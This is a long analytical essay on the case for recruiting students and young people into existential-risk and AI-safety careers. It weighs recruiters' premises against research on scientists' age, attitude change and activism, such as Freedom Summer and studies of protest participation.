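# Recruiting talented young people into existential risk work: the argument and the evidence

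## The case for recruiting early, premise by premise

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity would never recover. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the rest able to rebuild would not qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord has guessed that the total risk over the next hundred years is about one in six. He attributes most of it to engineered pandemics and unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reproduces his figures in *The case for reducing existential risks*, but warns that people work on these problems because they already think them important, so their estimates probably run high.

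Organisations that try to reduce existential risks have recruited mainly among students and recent graduates. Much of this recruiting comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement begun around 2010 that tries to find and do what helps others most. Many of its members hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Student groups introduce these ideas on campus, with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours, which traces its origin to a lecture two Oxford students gave in 2011, advises people on careers and has put most of its effort into AI since early 2025. Its biggest funder is the foundation Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The foundation also funds recruiting elsewhere, including through two grants totalling $380,800 for a summer fellowship at the University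 of Chicago in which undergraduates and graduate students research AI and other existential risks (Good Ventures, *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*, 2025).

These organisations mostly look for people early in their careers, from the last years of school to about ten years after a first degree. 80,000 Hours has widened its target over time. It at first concentrated on talented graduates in their twenties. Giving What We Can's *80,000 Hours*, an older profile of the charity, gives the audience as graduates aged 20 to 35. The current strategy (80,000 Hours, 2026) names ages 18 to 45, though the charity still aims its website mostly at the younger end.

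Recruiting of this kind is a form of field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a field rather than doing its research or policy work. Its appeal is that one person's effort can lead many others to work in the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose AI safety courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time jobs in the field. Many of them would have entered the field anyway, so the courses should be judged by their counterfactual impact, the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them. If one in ten of the thousand would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the courses account for about 100 careers. 80,000 Hours chose one in ten as a cautious assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

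### The six premises

Taken together, recruiters' statements make an argument with five premises.

1. Young people are less attached to established ideas, so an unfamiliar cause gets a better hearing from them.
2. They have fewer responsibilities, so acting on the cause costs them less.
3. Meeting the cause early changes which career they choose.
4. Recruiters can find the most able people while those people are still young.
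5. A longer career gives more total impact.

The argument also needs a premise that recruiters seldom state.

6. The field can employ and supervise those who arrive.

The premises work like factors in a product. A recruiter's counterfactual impact is roughly the number of people who change career because of the recruiting, multiplied by the chance that each finds a useful post, the value of a year's work in that post, and the number of years each person stays. If any factor is close to zero, so is the impact. For example, a group that persuades fifty brilliant students to change career achieves very little if nobody can hire them.

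Claire Zabel, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, has given the most compact version of the argument. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The recruitment opportunity*, she calls the university years "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans", and adds that she knows of no other place or time with such a density of extremely gifted people. Her remark combines three premises, about students' openness to new values, their choice of career, and the concentration of talent at universities. One premise can hold without the others. For example, a student may take on new values and still choose an unrelated career.

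Organisers who work directly with students are more cautious about the premise of openness. An organiser at the University of British Columbia reports in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that students often need months or years of exposure before they absorb the arguments about AI risk, and that few people ever restructure their lives around an idea. The same organiser qualifies the premise about responsibilities, because financial pressure and family expectations keep some students out of a career with such an uncertain outcome. Jessica McCurdy (2022), in *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, lists "not locked in" first among her reasons for approaching students. That no doubt describes many students, but it is less true of those with debts and a family to support.

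The Centre for Effective Altruism argues that university is the last time most people will seriously consider so many career paths. A commenter on *The mistakes of focusing on student outreach in EA*, a critique of this approach, said that undergraduates quite often switch from biology to economics, while biologists of 40 almost never do. Another commenter replied that the biologist doesn't need to switch, since professionals can move into useful posts with the skills they already have. Who is right depends on which skills the field lacks. Recruiters have to reach people before they specialise if the work requires rare skills that take a decade to learn, but they have to reach experienced professionals if it requires knowing how a ministry or a laboratory runs.

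The premise about talent rests on two assumptions listed in 80,000 Hours' 2026 strategy. One is that career impact in the most important areas is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for a large share of the total. The other is that people who end up with a lot of impact are more likely to have had a lot of potential when young. Recruiters meet people who stand out when young, so they need the stronger assumption that such people are likely to do outstanding work later. Even if nine in ten of those who eventually do outstanding work stood out at 20, it could be that only one in fifty of those who stood out at 20 ever does such work.

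80,000 Hours takes its name from the premise about career length: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. *Why You Should Become a University Group Organizer* quotes a 2021 estimate that ten highly engaged alumni of a campus centre, each adding $2 million of value a year over a 40-year career, would produce around $80 million of value at a discount rate of 20% a year, before any allowance for what they would have done anyway. If the yearly value stays constant, however, the last thirty years supply only about a sixth of that sum, so the length of the career affects the estimate surprisingly little. Fast progress in AI also makes a long career matter less. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises organisers who expect transformative systems soon to put graduate students and skilled researchers first, because they could contribute within two or three years.

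The case for recruiting early assumes that the field can take people in. A critic in *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups hard towards AI* doubts this, and thinks that fewer than 1% of a student group's members will be able to get jobs in AI safety. Even if the critic is right, on the heavy-tailed view a group might justify its existence through two or three people. But those people still need someone to train them, and 80,000 Hours grants that the field has many early-career people and few experienced managers.

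### Shlegeris's case for starting at school

The fullest statement of the argument concerns a younger group, secondary-school pupils. In 2020 Buck Shlegeris, later chief technology officer of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that the movement had become too pessimistic about them. Several attempts to interest pupils had failed, and many members had concluded that school was too early. Shlegeris blamed the way those attempts were run, because they were short and selected their audience by little except age. He predicted that a few hours of talks to a few hundred arbitrarily chosen undergraduates would disappoint just as much. He thought the fairer comparison was with selective camps that recruit pupils who have done well in science and mathematics olympiads.

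Some of his reasons extend the premises above to even younger people. People seem harder to recruit once they reach their thirties, so people under 20 may be easier still to recruit. Pupils have free time to explore ideas, especially between school and university, and fewer organisations compete for their attention. If people are open to such ideas only for a limited time, recruiters who reach them during it will win over some whom later recruiters would miss, and so have more counterfactual impact.

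He also believed that the movement has tools that help people think better, and that a person who learns them at 16 has longer to practise. At a small workshop he ran for people fairly new to longtermism, about two-thirds of the participants said they had heard of effective altruism before they were 18, and most of the other committed longtermists he had asked wished they had. This is weak evidence, because everyone he asked had already stayed, and nobody counted the people who heard of the movement at 16 and lost interest. He cited survey data suggesting that people who join young change their preferred cause more often. He took this as a good sign, because they would then be more likely to end up on an important one, but the same readiness to change could also lead them to leave the movement.

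Shlegeris suggested that the young are easier to persuade because they have "lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting", which fits poorly with the other reasons for recruiting early. If he is right, pupils are easy to recruit. But the premise about established ideas relies on young people weighing strange arguments on their merits, not on their being easily impressed. If a mediocre recruiter can win someone over, the next recruiter may do so just as easily for some other cause. Similarly, one commenter said that good pupils work hard to please authority figures and may sincerely endorse views that they will not hold for long.

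He conceded a good deal, though he found none of it decisive:

- Talent is less concentrated in schools than in top universities, and harder to assess at that age.
- Pupils who take up these ideas early may feel alienated from the people around them and lose the patience that good grades require.
- They may drop the intellectual hobbies that would have made them better thinkers, or find the ideas disorienting.
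- They need longer before they can do useful work, a cost he estimated with a yearly discount.
- Outreach to minors is politically delicate and brings a risk of abuse.

The risk of abuse got one line in the post, and a commenter replied that it deserved far more.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed that the pessimism had gone too far but still preferred recruiting at universities. He noted that a pupil could drift away during four years of study, whereas a recruiter can talk to a university student about a job. He also doubted that early advice changes much, because sensible adults already tell pupils to aim for a good university and take quantitative subjects. The movement's distinctive claim, that some causes are a hundred times more valuable than others, matters more for later decisions, he thought. Todd and Shlegeris mainly disagreed about how much better the movement's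 advice to a 16-year-old is than what the 16-year-old would hear anyway, and neither had a measurement of the difference.

By 2022 Open Philanthropy was paying student organisers at universities directly. Bergal and Zabel, who ran the work, had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers they had evaluated. They feared that generous pay would attract people who did not share the aim of reducing existential risk. Bergal was especially wary of ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the subject, who could misrepresent it to large numbers of students and put off the promising ones. Open Philanthropy later handed the funding of AI safety organisers to a smaller organisation (Kairos, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*).

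The same few people appear throughout this literature. Shlegeris credited many of his points to Zabel, the Centre for Effective Altruism quotes both in support of its own programme, and Zabel helped decide which organisers Open Philanthropy would fund. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

### Three conclusions that recruiters run together

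A reader who accepts all six premises might conclude that young people are easier to recruit, that they do better work, or that they achieve more over a lifetime. Each of these can be true while the other two are false. The invented figures below compare recruiting 20-year-old students with recruiting 45-year-old civil servants. "Approaches" is the number of conversations it takes to gain one recruit, and the value of a year's work is in arbitrary units.

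| The only conclusion that holds | Recruit | Approaches | Value of a year's work | Years in the field | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The young are easier to recruit | Student | 10 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| | Civil servant | 50 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| The young do better work | Student | 200 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| | Civil servant | 50 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| The young achieve more over a lifetime | Student | 80 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
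| | Civil servant | 50 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

In the top pair, the student joins readily, does junior work and leaves at 26. The student in the middle pair is a gifted mathematician whom every employer wants. This student is hard to recruit, does excellent work for five years and then leaves. The student in the last pair is not easy to persuade and is less useful than the civil servant in any given year, but stays for four decades.

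The recruiter can't work out whom to approach from any of the three conclusions. When the lifetime total is divided by the number of approaches, the civil servant yields 1.2 units per conversation, more than the students in all three cases (0.6, 0.125 and 1.0). Other figures would reverse this result. *The mistakes of focusing on student outreach in EA* likewise argues, without the arithmetic, that concentrating on students may be a mistake even if they are ten times more likely to get involved.

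Recruiters generally do not claim that young people do better work. McCurdy's slides say that impact typically peaks in a person's fifties and sixties, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* puts most people's peak productivity between 40 and 50, and the charity's strategy says that older people can often contribute sooner. The case for recruiting young people therefore has to rest on their being easier to recruit and having more working years ahead. Even then, the choice between a student and a civil servant matters only when the recruiter's time is scarce. One more reader of the 80,000 Hours website costs the charity almost nothing, whatever the reader's age. But an hour of one-to-one advice can go to only one person, and the charity says it chooses whom to advise by how much more impact it expects its help to produce.

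## Are young people less attached to established ideas?

The case for recruiting early depends heavily on young people being easier to win over, and recruiters trace this to a weaker attachment to established ideas. They may mean any of four things:

- Young people accept new ideas sooner than their elders.
- Young people come up with more new ideas.
- Newcomers to a field question what its members take for granted, and most newcomers are young.
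- Young people are easy to persuade, whether or not the idea is any good.

A recruiter has reason to care which of these is true. Someone who readily accepts an unfamiliar cause may never have an original idea about it. If the advantage comes from being new to the field, a 50-year-old who changes profession will be as useful as a student. And if young people are merely easy to persuade, recruiting many of them is no evidence that the arguments are sound.

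### Who accepts a new idea first

The physicist Max Planck needed twenty years to convince his colleagues of his quantum hypothesis. He concluded that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Historians of science call this Planck's principle, and many people know it as "science advances one funeral at a time."

*Planck's Principle*, a well-known 1978 paper by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, used what British scientists wrote about evolution in the ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 to test whether younger scientists accepted it sooner. Later writers report the result in opposite ways. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that age had no influence in a sample of 78 scientists. Others stress that the scientists who still rejected evolution in 1869 were about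 ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the holdouts were a small minority and age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance, which made it a poor predictor of how any one scientist would respond.

Other episodes fit the principle no better. Hektoen International also reports that older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones, perhaps because senior scientists can back a doubtful theory at little risk, while junior ones still have to make their reputations. The historian H. Gilman McCann found that the first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists took the lead in adopting it only after 1785, when it was already gaining acceptance. If ideas about existential risk spread the same way,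 personal contact will matter more than youth while those ideas are still disputed.

Young people's greater openness to new ideas is clearer in everyday research. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyzes the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to trace when new ideas first appear and who then uses them. It finds that younger researchers build on recent ideas more often. However, the teams most likely to do so pair a young first author with a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually heads the laboratory. Young researchers therefore seem most likely to try new ideas when someone more experienced supervises them.

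In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested whether research fields change after a leading scientist dies. Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. The study identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been working and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. This increase was largest for the most cited papers, at about 38% for those in the top 1%.

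So fields do change when a dominant figure dies, but the scientists who brought in different ideas were mostly outsiders from other fields, and Azoulay and colleagues note that they were not necessarily novices. Of the papers they could trace, about half came from authors who had never published in the subfield before, and only 1.24% came from people publishing for the first time anywhere. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that award federal research grants and only three edited journals, so few could have blocked rivals directly. More likely, outsiders had shied away from challenging a famous name.

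### Who produces new ideas

Judging by Nobel prizes, young people do a smaller share of great science than they did a century ago. In *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (2011), Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg examined 525 prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1900 to 2008, using laureates' ages when they made the discovery rather than when they received the award. Before 1905, laureates did about two-thirds of their prize-winning work before 40, and about a fifth before 30. By 2000, almost none of it came from people under 30, and in physics only 19% came from people under 40.

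The share of prize-winning physics done by people under 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, when physicists were building quantum mechanics. When a field has just discarded its foundations, young people can reach its frontier quickly because they have less to learn first. Recruiters could fairly argue that research on AI risk resembles physics in the 1920s more than modern chemistry. The same argument works badly for biosecurity or arms control, where much depends on knowing how laboratories and governments operate.

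Prize-winners' ages also depend on when institutions allow people to work independently. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* cites US National Institutes of Health figures showing that the average age of first-time grant-holders with a PhD rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. A scientist who has to wait until 41 for her own laboratory will probably make fewer discoveries at 30, however original she is. The 2008 paper also describes the research on age and creativity as divided.

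In the largest recent study, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans claim to have found why the research is divided. They circulated the study in 2025 as *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, and *Science* published it in May 2026. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, they followed 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. They found that as academic age (the number of years since a scientist's first publication) increases, novelty rises and disruption falls, where novelty means connecting ideas that nobody had connected before and disruption means replacing old ideas with new ones.

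They also found what they call a nostalgia effect. With each year of a scientist's career, the average age of the papers they cite rises by about a month. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before the scientist's first publication. In an earlier version of the research, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found that the average age of a scientist's references rises from eight to twelve years over a forty-year career, and faster for those who succeed early. Older scientists were also more likely to criticise the work of younger ones.

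If people remain attached to the ideas they read when starting out, a student who joins the field at 20 may spend decades relying on the arguments that were current that year. Recruiting young people would then spare existential risk research old commitments from other fields, but would leave it with a generation attached to an early version of its own ideas.

### How the disruption index works

The claim about disruption rests on a single measure, the disruption index. It sorts later papers into three groups according to how they cite a given paper, called the focal paper:

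- *i* is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references;
- *j* is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references;
- *k* is the number that cite its references but ignore the focal paper.

The index is then

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

The disruption index runs from −1 to 1 and assumes that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors stop citing that work. Suppose eight later papers cite only the paper being scored, two cite both it and its references, and ten cite only its references. The index is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the top tenth on this index fell sharply with academic age in every field.

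Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reply in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the index records only citing habits. A paper cited by just three later papers, two of which don't cite its references, scores 0.33. That is higher than the example above, though nobody would call the paper a breakthrough. They then reanalysed the data behind the *Science* study by country. Cui and his co-authors had contrasted disruptive young workforces in China and India with older ones in the United States and Britain. By the same index, the most disruptive countries in the world were Iraq, where 57.5% of articles had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56%. India came 26th and China 66th. Scientists in Iraq, Nigeria and China had almost the same average academic age, so age can't explain why China scored less than half as high as Iraq.

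The critics offer more ordinary explanations. Small and poorly funded research systems may have unusual citing habits, or their scientists may replace international references with local ones. Larrègue and Gingras also doubt the study's evidence that keeping older academics in their jobs slows science. After the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, American papers came to cite older work than British ones, but only by about three months, and the difference was statistically significant in only two years.

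Their objection is a stronger argument against the index than against the idea that scientists change with age. A fault that distorts comparisons between Nigeria and China need not distort a comparison between the same scientist at 30 and at 60. But young scientists may score higher only because they and their readers cite differently. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, found that senior authors cite older work almost entirely because they cite more foundational papers, over ten years old, and not because their research is less innovative. She adds that young researchers are probably less familiar with those papers. A reference list therefore can't show whether young scientists left out older papers because they didn't know them or because they were less attached to the ideas in them.

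Evans and Wu describe their study's findings differently. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", while Wu told Pittwire that older people are no less creative, but creative in a different way. Wu's description fits the rise in novelty better.

### Newcomers of any age

If attachment builds up through years in one field, people who keep changing fields should escape it. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, tested this by measuring how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish. They fitted the formula F ~ N^β to each career, where N is the number of papers so far and F is the number of fields they cover. A high β means the scientist is a generalist. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, has a β of 0.72, so when his number of papers grew tenfold, the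 number of fields he had covered grew about fivefold. Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist, has a β of 0.23, so the number of fields he had covered less than doubled over the same growth in papers.

The team then calculated how often papers by 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years reached the top 5% on the disruption index. The share fell with academic age for both generalists and specialists. But it was higher for generalists throughout, and late in their careers they were about as disruptive as specialists at the start of theirs. Lin and colleagues suggest that each move makes a scientist a beginner again and weakens the influence of early training. They also found that generalists cite newer work and publish fewer papers a year.

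This finding has every weakness of the index, and Lin and Wu also worked on the study that Larrègue and Gingras criticised. It is also a correlation. Original people may get bored and change fields, in which case making an unoriginal specialist move would achieve nothing. Still, the finding is consistent with what happened after the deaths of star scientists, a result that doesn't depend on the index. It also fits the finding of Cui and colleagues that scientists who change topics or institutions, or work with younger co-authors, cite newer research. This is awkward for recruiters who focus on young people, because a 48-year-old epidemiologist who turns to engineered pandemics, or a lawyer who turns to AI, brings a newcomer's perspective as well as two decades of experience.

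Company founders provide a useful contrast because their success has little to do with citations. Using US Census Bureau records, Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda found in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020) that founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new firms were on average 45 years old when they started. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to build such a firm, and experience in the same industry raised the odds considerably. The advantage of experience runs against the praise of newcomers, probably because founders have to hire, sell and raise money as well as have an idea. Much existential risk work is similar. A field that wants new organisations therefore has reason to look for founders in their forties, even if it wants newcomers to supply its research questions.

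### Opinion on extinction risk by age

Results about evolution and biomedicine may not apply to the claim that humanity could die out this century. Opinion polls are more relevant, and they do not show that young people are especially worried about AI. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 29. However, Pew asked about everyday uses, and people who are concerned about those may never have thought about extinction.

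Many young people are open to the idea that humanity will end. In a survey about climate change that Caroline Hickman and colleagues published in 2021, 56% of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey included nobody older, so it can't show that young people are more open to the idea than older people.

The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) polled the kind of student that recruiters most want. Of the 326 undergraduates who answered, 40% believed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority as urgent as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. When the research group Rethink Priorities showed that statement to about 2,400 American adults in 2023, around 59% agreed with it. The dates and samples differ, and Harvard's students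 may have been more sceptical than most people their age, but the comparison does not support the idea that elite students are unusually receptive.

A recruiter might answer that averages don't matter. Harvard College has about 7,000 undergraduates, and if a tenth of the 40% were willing to hear more, that would be 280 people, far more than a student group can advise one by one. This is a good reason to recruit at Harvard, but it depends on the concentration of able people there and would hold even if the students were no more open-minded than their professors.

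Some of those professors' peers have changed their minds publicly. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but the abilities of the newest language models convinced him he was wrong. That same year Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, began to warn of catastrophic risks at 59, and he has since moved much of his research to AI safety.

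Bengio's own account gives some support to the premise that young people are less attached to established ideas. He had met the arguments about AI risk years earlier and had not taken them seriously enough, and he has written that it is psychologically hard to accept that decades of well-meant research could do harm. Students don't face that difficulty because they haven't spent decades on research. But Bengio did overcome his attachment, and his expertise helped him see how fast AI systems were improving. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, saw the same systems and rejected both men's warnings. All three were eminent and close to or past 60, so neither age nor eminence can explain the disagreement.

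Hinton and Bengio brought the subject to governments and newspapers that no group of undergraduates could have reached, so persuading one Bengio would justify years spent approaching a hundred professors. But these two cases don't show how many senior scientists would listen, because nobody hears about those who dismissed the argument.

### Openness or suggestibility

Shlegeris granted that younger people may be easier to persuade because they expect less knowledge from the person persuading them. This is the most uncomfortable reading of the premise, because open-minded and suggestible students look the same to a recruiter. Both find the argument convincing and come back the following week. The difference would appear only if the argument were bad, when an open-minded student would be less likely to accept it but a suggestible one would still respond to the speaker's confidence and be persuaded.

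In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin compared two theories using American election surveys in which the same people were interviewed repeatedly over four years. According to the first theory, people become steadily more rigid throughout life, while according to the second, they are impressionable until early adulthood and settle soon afterwards. The second theory fitted the data better. Political attitudes were least stable among people aged 18 to 25, and age made little difference after that.

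On this evidence, people are especially impressionable during their university years, but a recruiter has little reason to prefer people of 30 to people of 50. A pupil who takes up a cause at 16 still has most of the impressionable years ahead, which strengthens Todd's case for waiting until university. Penny Visser and Krosnick reported in 1998 that people become easier to persuade again in old age, which is not usually taken as a sign of intellectual independence.

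Views that people form as students can last if the people around them share those views. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College in Vermont, many of whom came from conservative families and became more liberal there. Most were still liberal when researchers followed up in the 1960s and again in 1984. Newcomb noticed that they had often married and befriended people who agreed with them, so their loyalty to these views is poor evidence that they had weighed the arguments well at 20. Whether or not it is right, a movement can expect similar loyalty if it gives its recruits friends, housemates and employers.

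Recruiters have replies to this. When Shlegeris wrote of "converting" young people, several commenters objected to the word, one of them because of the cults and near-cults that had formed close to the movement. Another said he aimed to give people information so that they could make better decisions by their own standards. The organiser at the University of British Columbia found that students needed months or years to absorb the arguments about AI, so they plainly did not believe whatever they heard. And Bergal was wary of ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the subject, which suggests that at least one funder saw the danger of leaving impressionable students to poor teachers.

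These replies show good intentions and some sensible caution, but a sincere recruiter can still have a suggestible audience. An organiser could test this directly and inexpensively by giving students and mid-career professionals a strong argument for working on existential risk and a deliberately weak one, from speakers with the same apparent authority, and correcting any false impressions afterwards. If young people are more open-minded, the strong argument should persuade them more than it persuades the professionals, but the weak one should not. If both arguments persuade them more, recruiters are benefiting from the low bar that Shlegeris described.

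## Do fewer responsibilities make people readier to join?

A student convinced that humanity could die out this century may have to turn down a job offer or live for a year on a stipend to act on that belief. Recruiters expect this to be easier for someone without a spouse, children or a mortgage. Sociologists who study protest call such freedom biographical availability. Doug McAdam defined it in 1986 as the absence of personal constraints that would make taking part more demanding or risky, in a passage that Beyerlein and Hipp (2006) quote in *A two-stage model for a two-stage process*. Taking part takes time, money and energy, and the risks may be legal, social or physical. Researchers usually measure availability by marriage, children, employment and age.

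A 21-year-old with no partner, children or job might hear about an unpaid three-month research placement on engineered pandemics. She is available in McAdam's sense, but she may be unwilling to go because the subject doesn't interest her. If she is willing, her tolerance of risk may still be so low that she takes a safe graduate job instead. Or she may be willing to go and to take the risk but lack the means, such as savings, a visa that lets her work, or parents who could pay her rent if the placement didn't lead to further work. A 45-year-old surgeon with three children and a paid-off house has ample means but little freedom to use them.

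Recruiters can provide some of the money people need by paying a stipend, but they can do much less about a person's marriage or nervousness. It therefore helps to know which of these keeps people from joining.

### Who went to Mississippi

McAdam tested the idea on volunteers for Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign of the American civil rights movement. More than 1,000 people, most of them white students from northern colleges, went to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in improvised schools. Local segregationists murdered three of them within ten days, according to Publishers Weekly's review of McAdam's book *Freedom Summer*.

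McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew. All of them had volunteered, so he could look for what separates people who act on a conviction from those who only hold it.

Applicants who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants than those who did not. Beyerlein and Hipp report that married applicants were more likely to go than single ones, those with full-time jobs more likely than those without, and those over 22 more likely than those aged 18 to 21.

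This does not refute the recruiters' premise, because availability may have affected who applied. A parent of three was unlikely to apply, and McAdam noted that the applicants as a group were much freer of commitments than other Americans. Height is similarly little help in predicting which professional basketball players score most, because teams have already picked tall people. McAdam had no data on people who never applied, so he could not compare them with the applicants directly.

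McAdam later followed up 212 of those who went and 118 of those who withdrew. According to a student's summary of his *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), those who went remained more politically active than those who withdrew, especially if they kept in touch with one another. They also started full-time work later, earned less and divorced more often. Milan's *Personal costs of activism* reproduces a passage from McAdam's book that describes the volunteers, two decades later, as increasingly distant from mainstream society but mostly unrepentant.

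The summer may not have caused all of this. Those who went already had more experience of activism and more activist friends, and they might have stayed active anyway. The lower earnings are easier to link to activism, because volunteers looked for activist jobs and entered the labour market late.

Recruiters who point out that a student gives up little by joining are therefore counting only the immediate losses. The volunteers had few commitments in 1964, but many of them later lost income, and perhaps marriages too.

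Activism can also lead people to have fewer commitments. *Explaining the Political and Personal Consequences of Protest* compares ordinary activists, who had joined demonstrations when young, with non-activists in 1973 and again in 1982, when both groups were in their mid-thirties. Even after controlling for the factors that predict who protests, the study found that the former demonstrators had married later and were less likely to have children. So a survey that finds many unmarried people in a movement can't show on its own whether being single made it easier for them to join.

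### Being willing and taking part

Later researchers used surveys of the general public. In *Process and Protest*, Schussman and Soule (2005) used an American survey to compare biographical availability with two other explanations of who protests: political engagement and membership in networks through which people can be recruited. Their work supports the view that people often protest because somebody asked them to.

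Beyerlein and Hipp suspected that earlier studies had looked for the effect of responsibilities among the wrong people. People have to be willing to protest before they take part, and most of those studies had sampled people who were already committed to a cause. Beyerlein and Hipp instead used a 1996 survey of 1,332 American adults, which asked whether respondents would join a march against a government action they strongly opposed, and whether they had joined one in the past five years.

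Only about 9% had protested. The share rose with willingness to march, from under 1% of those who said they definitely would not, to 3% of those who probably would not, 13% of those who probably would and 23% of those who definitely would. Even in the most willing group, about three-quarters had not protested.

The model consists of two equations, estimated together. In simplified form they are:

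willingness = *A* × commitment + other factors

protest = *B* × willingness + *C* × commitment + other factors

Here *A* is the effect of a commitment, such as a full-time job, on willingness to protest. *B* is the effect of willingness on actual protest. *C* is whatever effect the commitment still has on protest among equally willing people.

For full-time workers compared with students, *A* was −0.486 and *B* was 0.584. Having a job therefore lowered protest by 0.486 × 0.584, or 0.284 on the model's own scale, by making people less willing. *C* was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Similarly, married people were about 40% less willing to march than single people, but among equally willing people marriage made no detectable difference.

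If recruiting for existential risk work is similar, a married 38-year-old with a full-time job is less likely than a student to sign up for an introductory course. But once she has signed up, her circumstances are no reason to expect her to drop out, so a recruiter would be wrong to reject her application because of them.

Other results do not fit well with the idea that activists are young and unattached. Marriage lowered willingness only among women, probably because wives do most of the housework and childcare. Having more children did not lower it, and people with children aged 6 to 12 were somewhat more willing to march.

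The most surprising result is that willingness peaked at around age 44 once the model allowed for marriage, work and study. A single student of 20 would therefore be less willing than a single student of 44. Beyerlein and Hipp suggest that this is because many young adults depend on their parents' money, and therefore on their approval, and have little experience of activism. They add that the peak may be specific to one generation, because people who were 44 in 1996 had grown up during the protests of the late 1960s and early 1970s.

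The survey asked about people's current willingness to protest but their past participation, so protesting may have increased willingness as well as resulted from it. Beyerlein and Hipp reran the model assuming it had, and their results held. A bigger problem for recruiters is that a career change takes years, far longer than the afternoon a march takes.

Studies of more demanding activism support the premise no better, though, like McAdam's, they sampled people who had already volunteered. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (Nepstad and Smith, 1999) examined Americans who applied to join harvest brigades in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Beyerlein and Hipp report that applicants with the least flexible jobs were more likely to go than those with the most flexible ones, and that middle-aged applicants were less likely to drop out than younger or older ones.

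*Explaining differential protest participation* used surveys at demonstrations in seven European countries in 2009 and 2010 to compare newcomers, people returning after a gap, repeat protesters and stalwarts. The groups differed in how free they were from other obligations, but this freedom did not increase steadily with how often people protested, so the most committed protesters were not simply those with the fewest obligations.

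In both Mississippi and Nicaragua, personal ties predicted who would go. Student groups provide many such ties, which may explain more of their success than their members' lack of children does.

### Debt and the choice of a first job

Few undergraduates have children, but many have loans, which can make a low salary as hard to accept as a mortgage would. In the early 2000s, a highly selective American university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants. *Constrained After College* (Rothstein and Rouse, 2007) used this change as a natural experiment on how debt affects graduates' choice of work. It found that debt led graduates to choose substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public-interest jobs.

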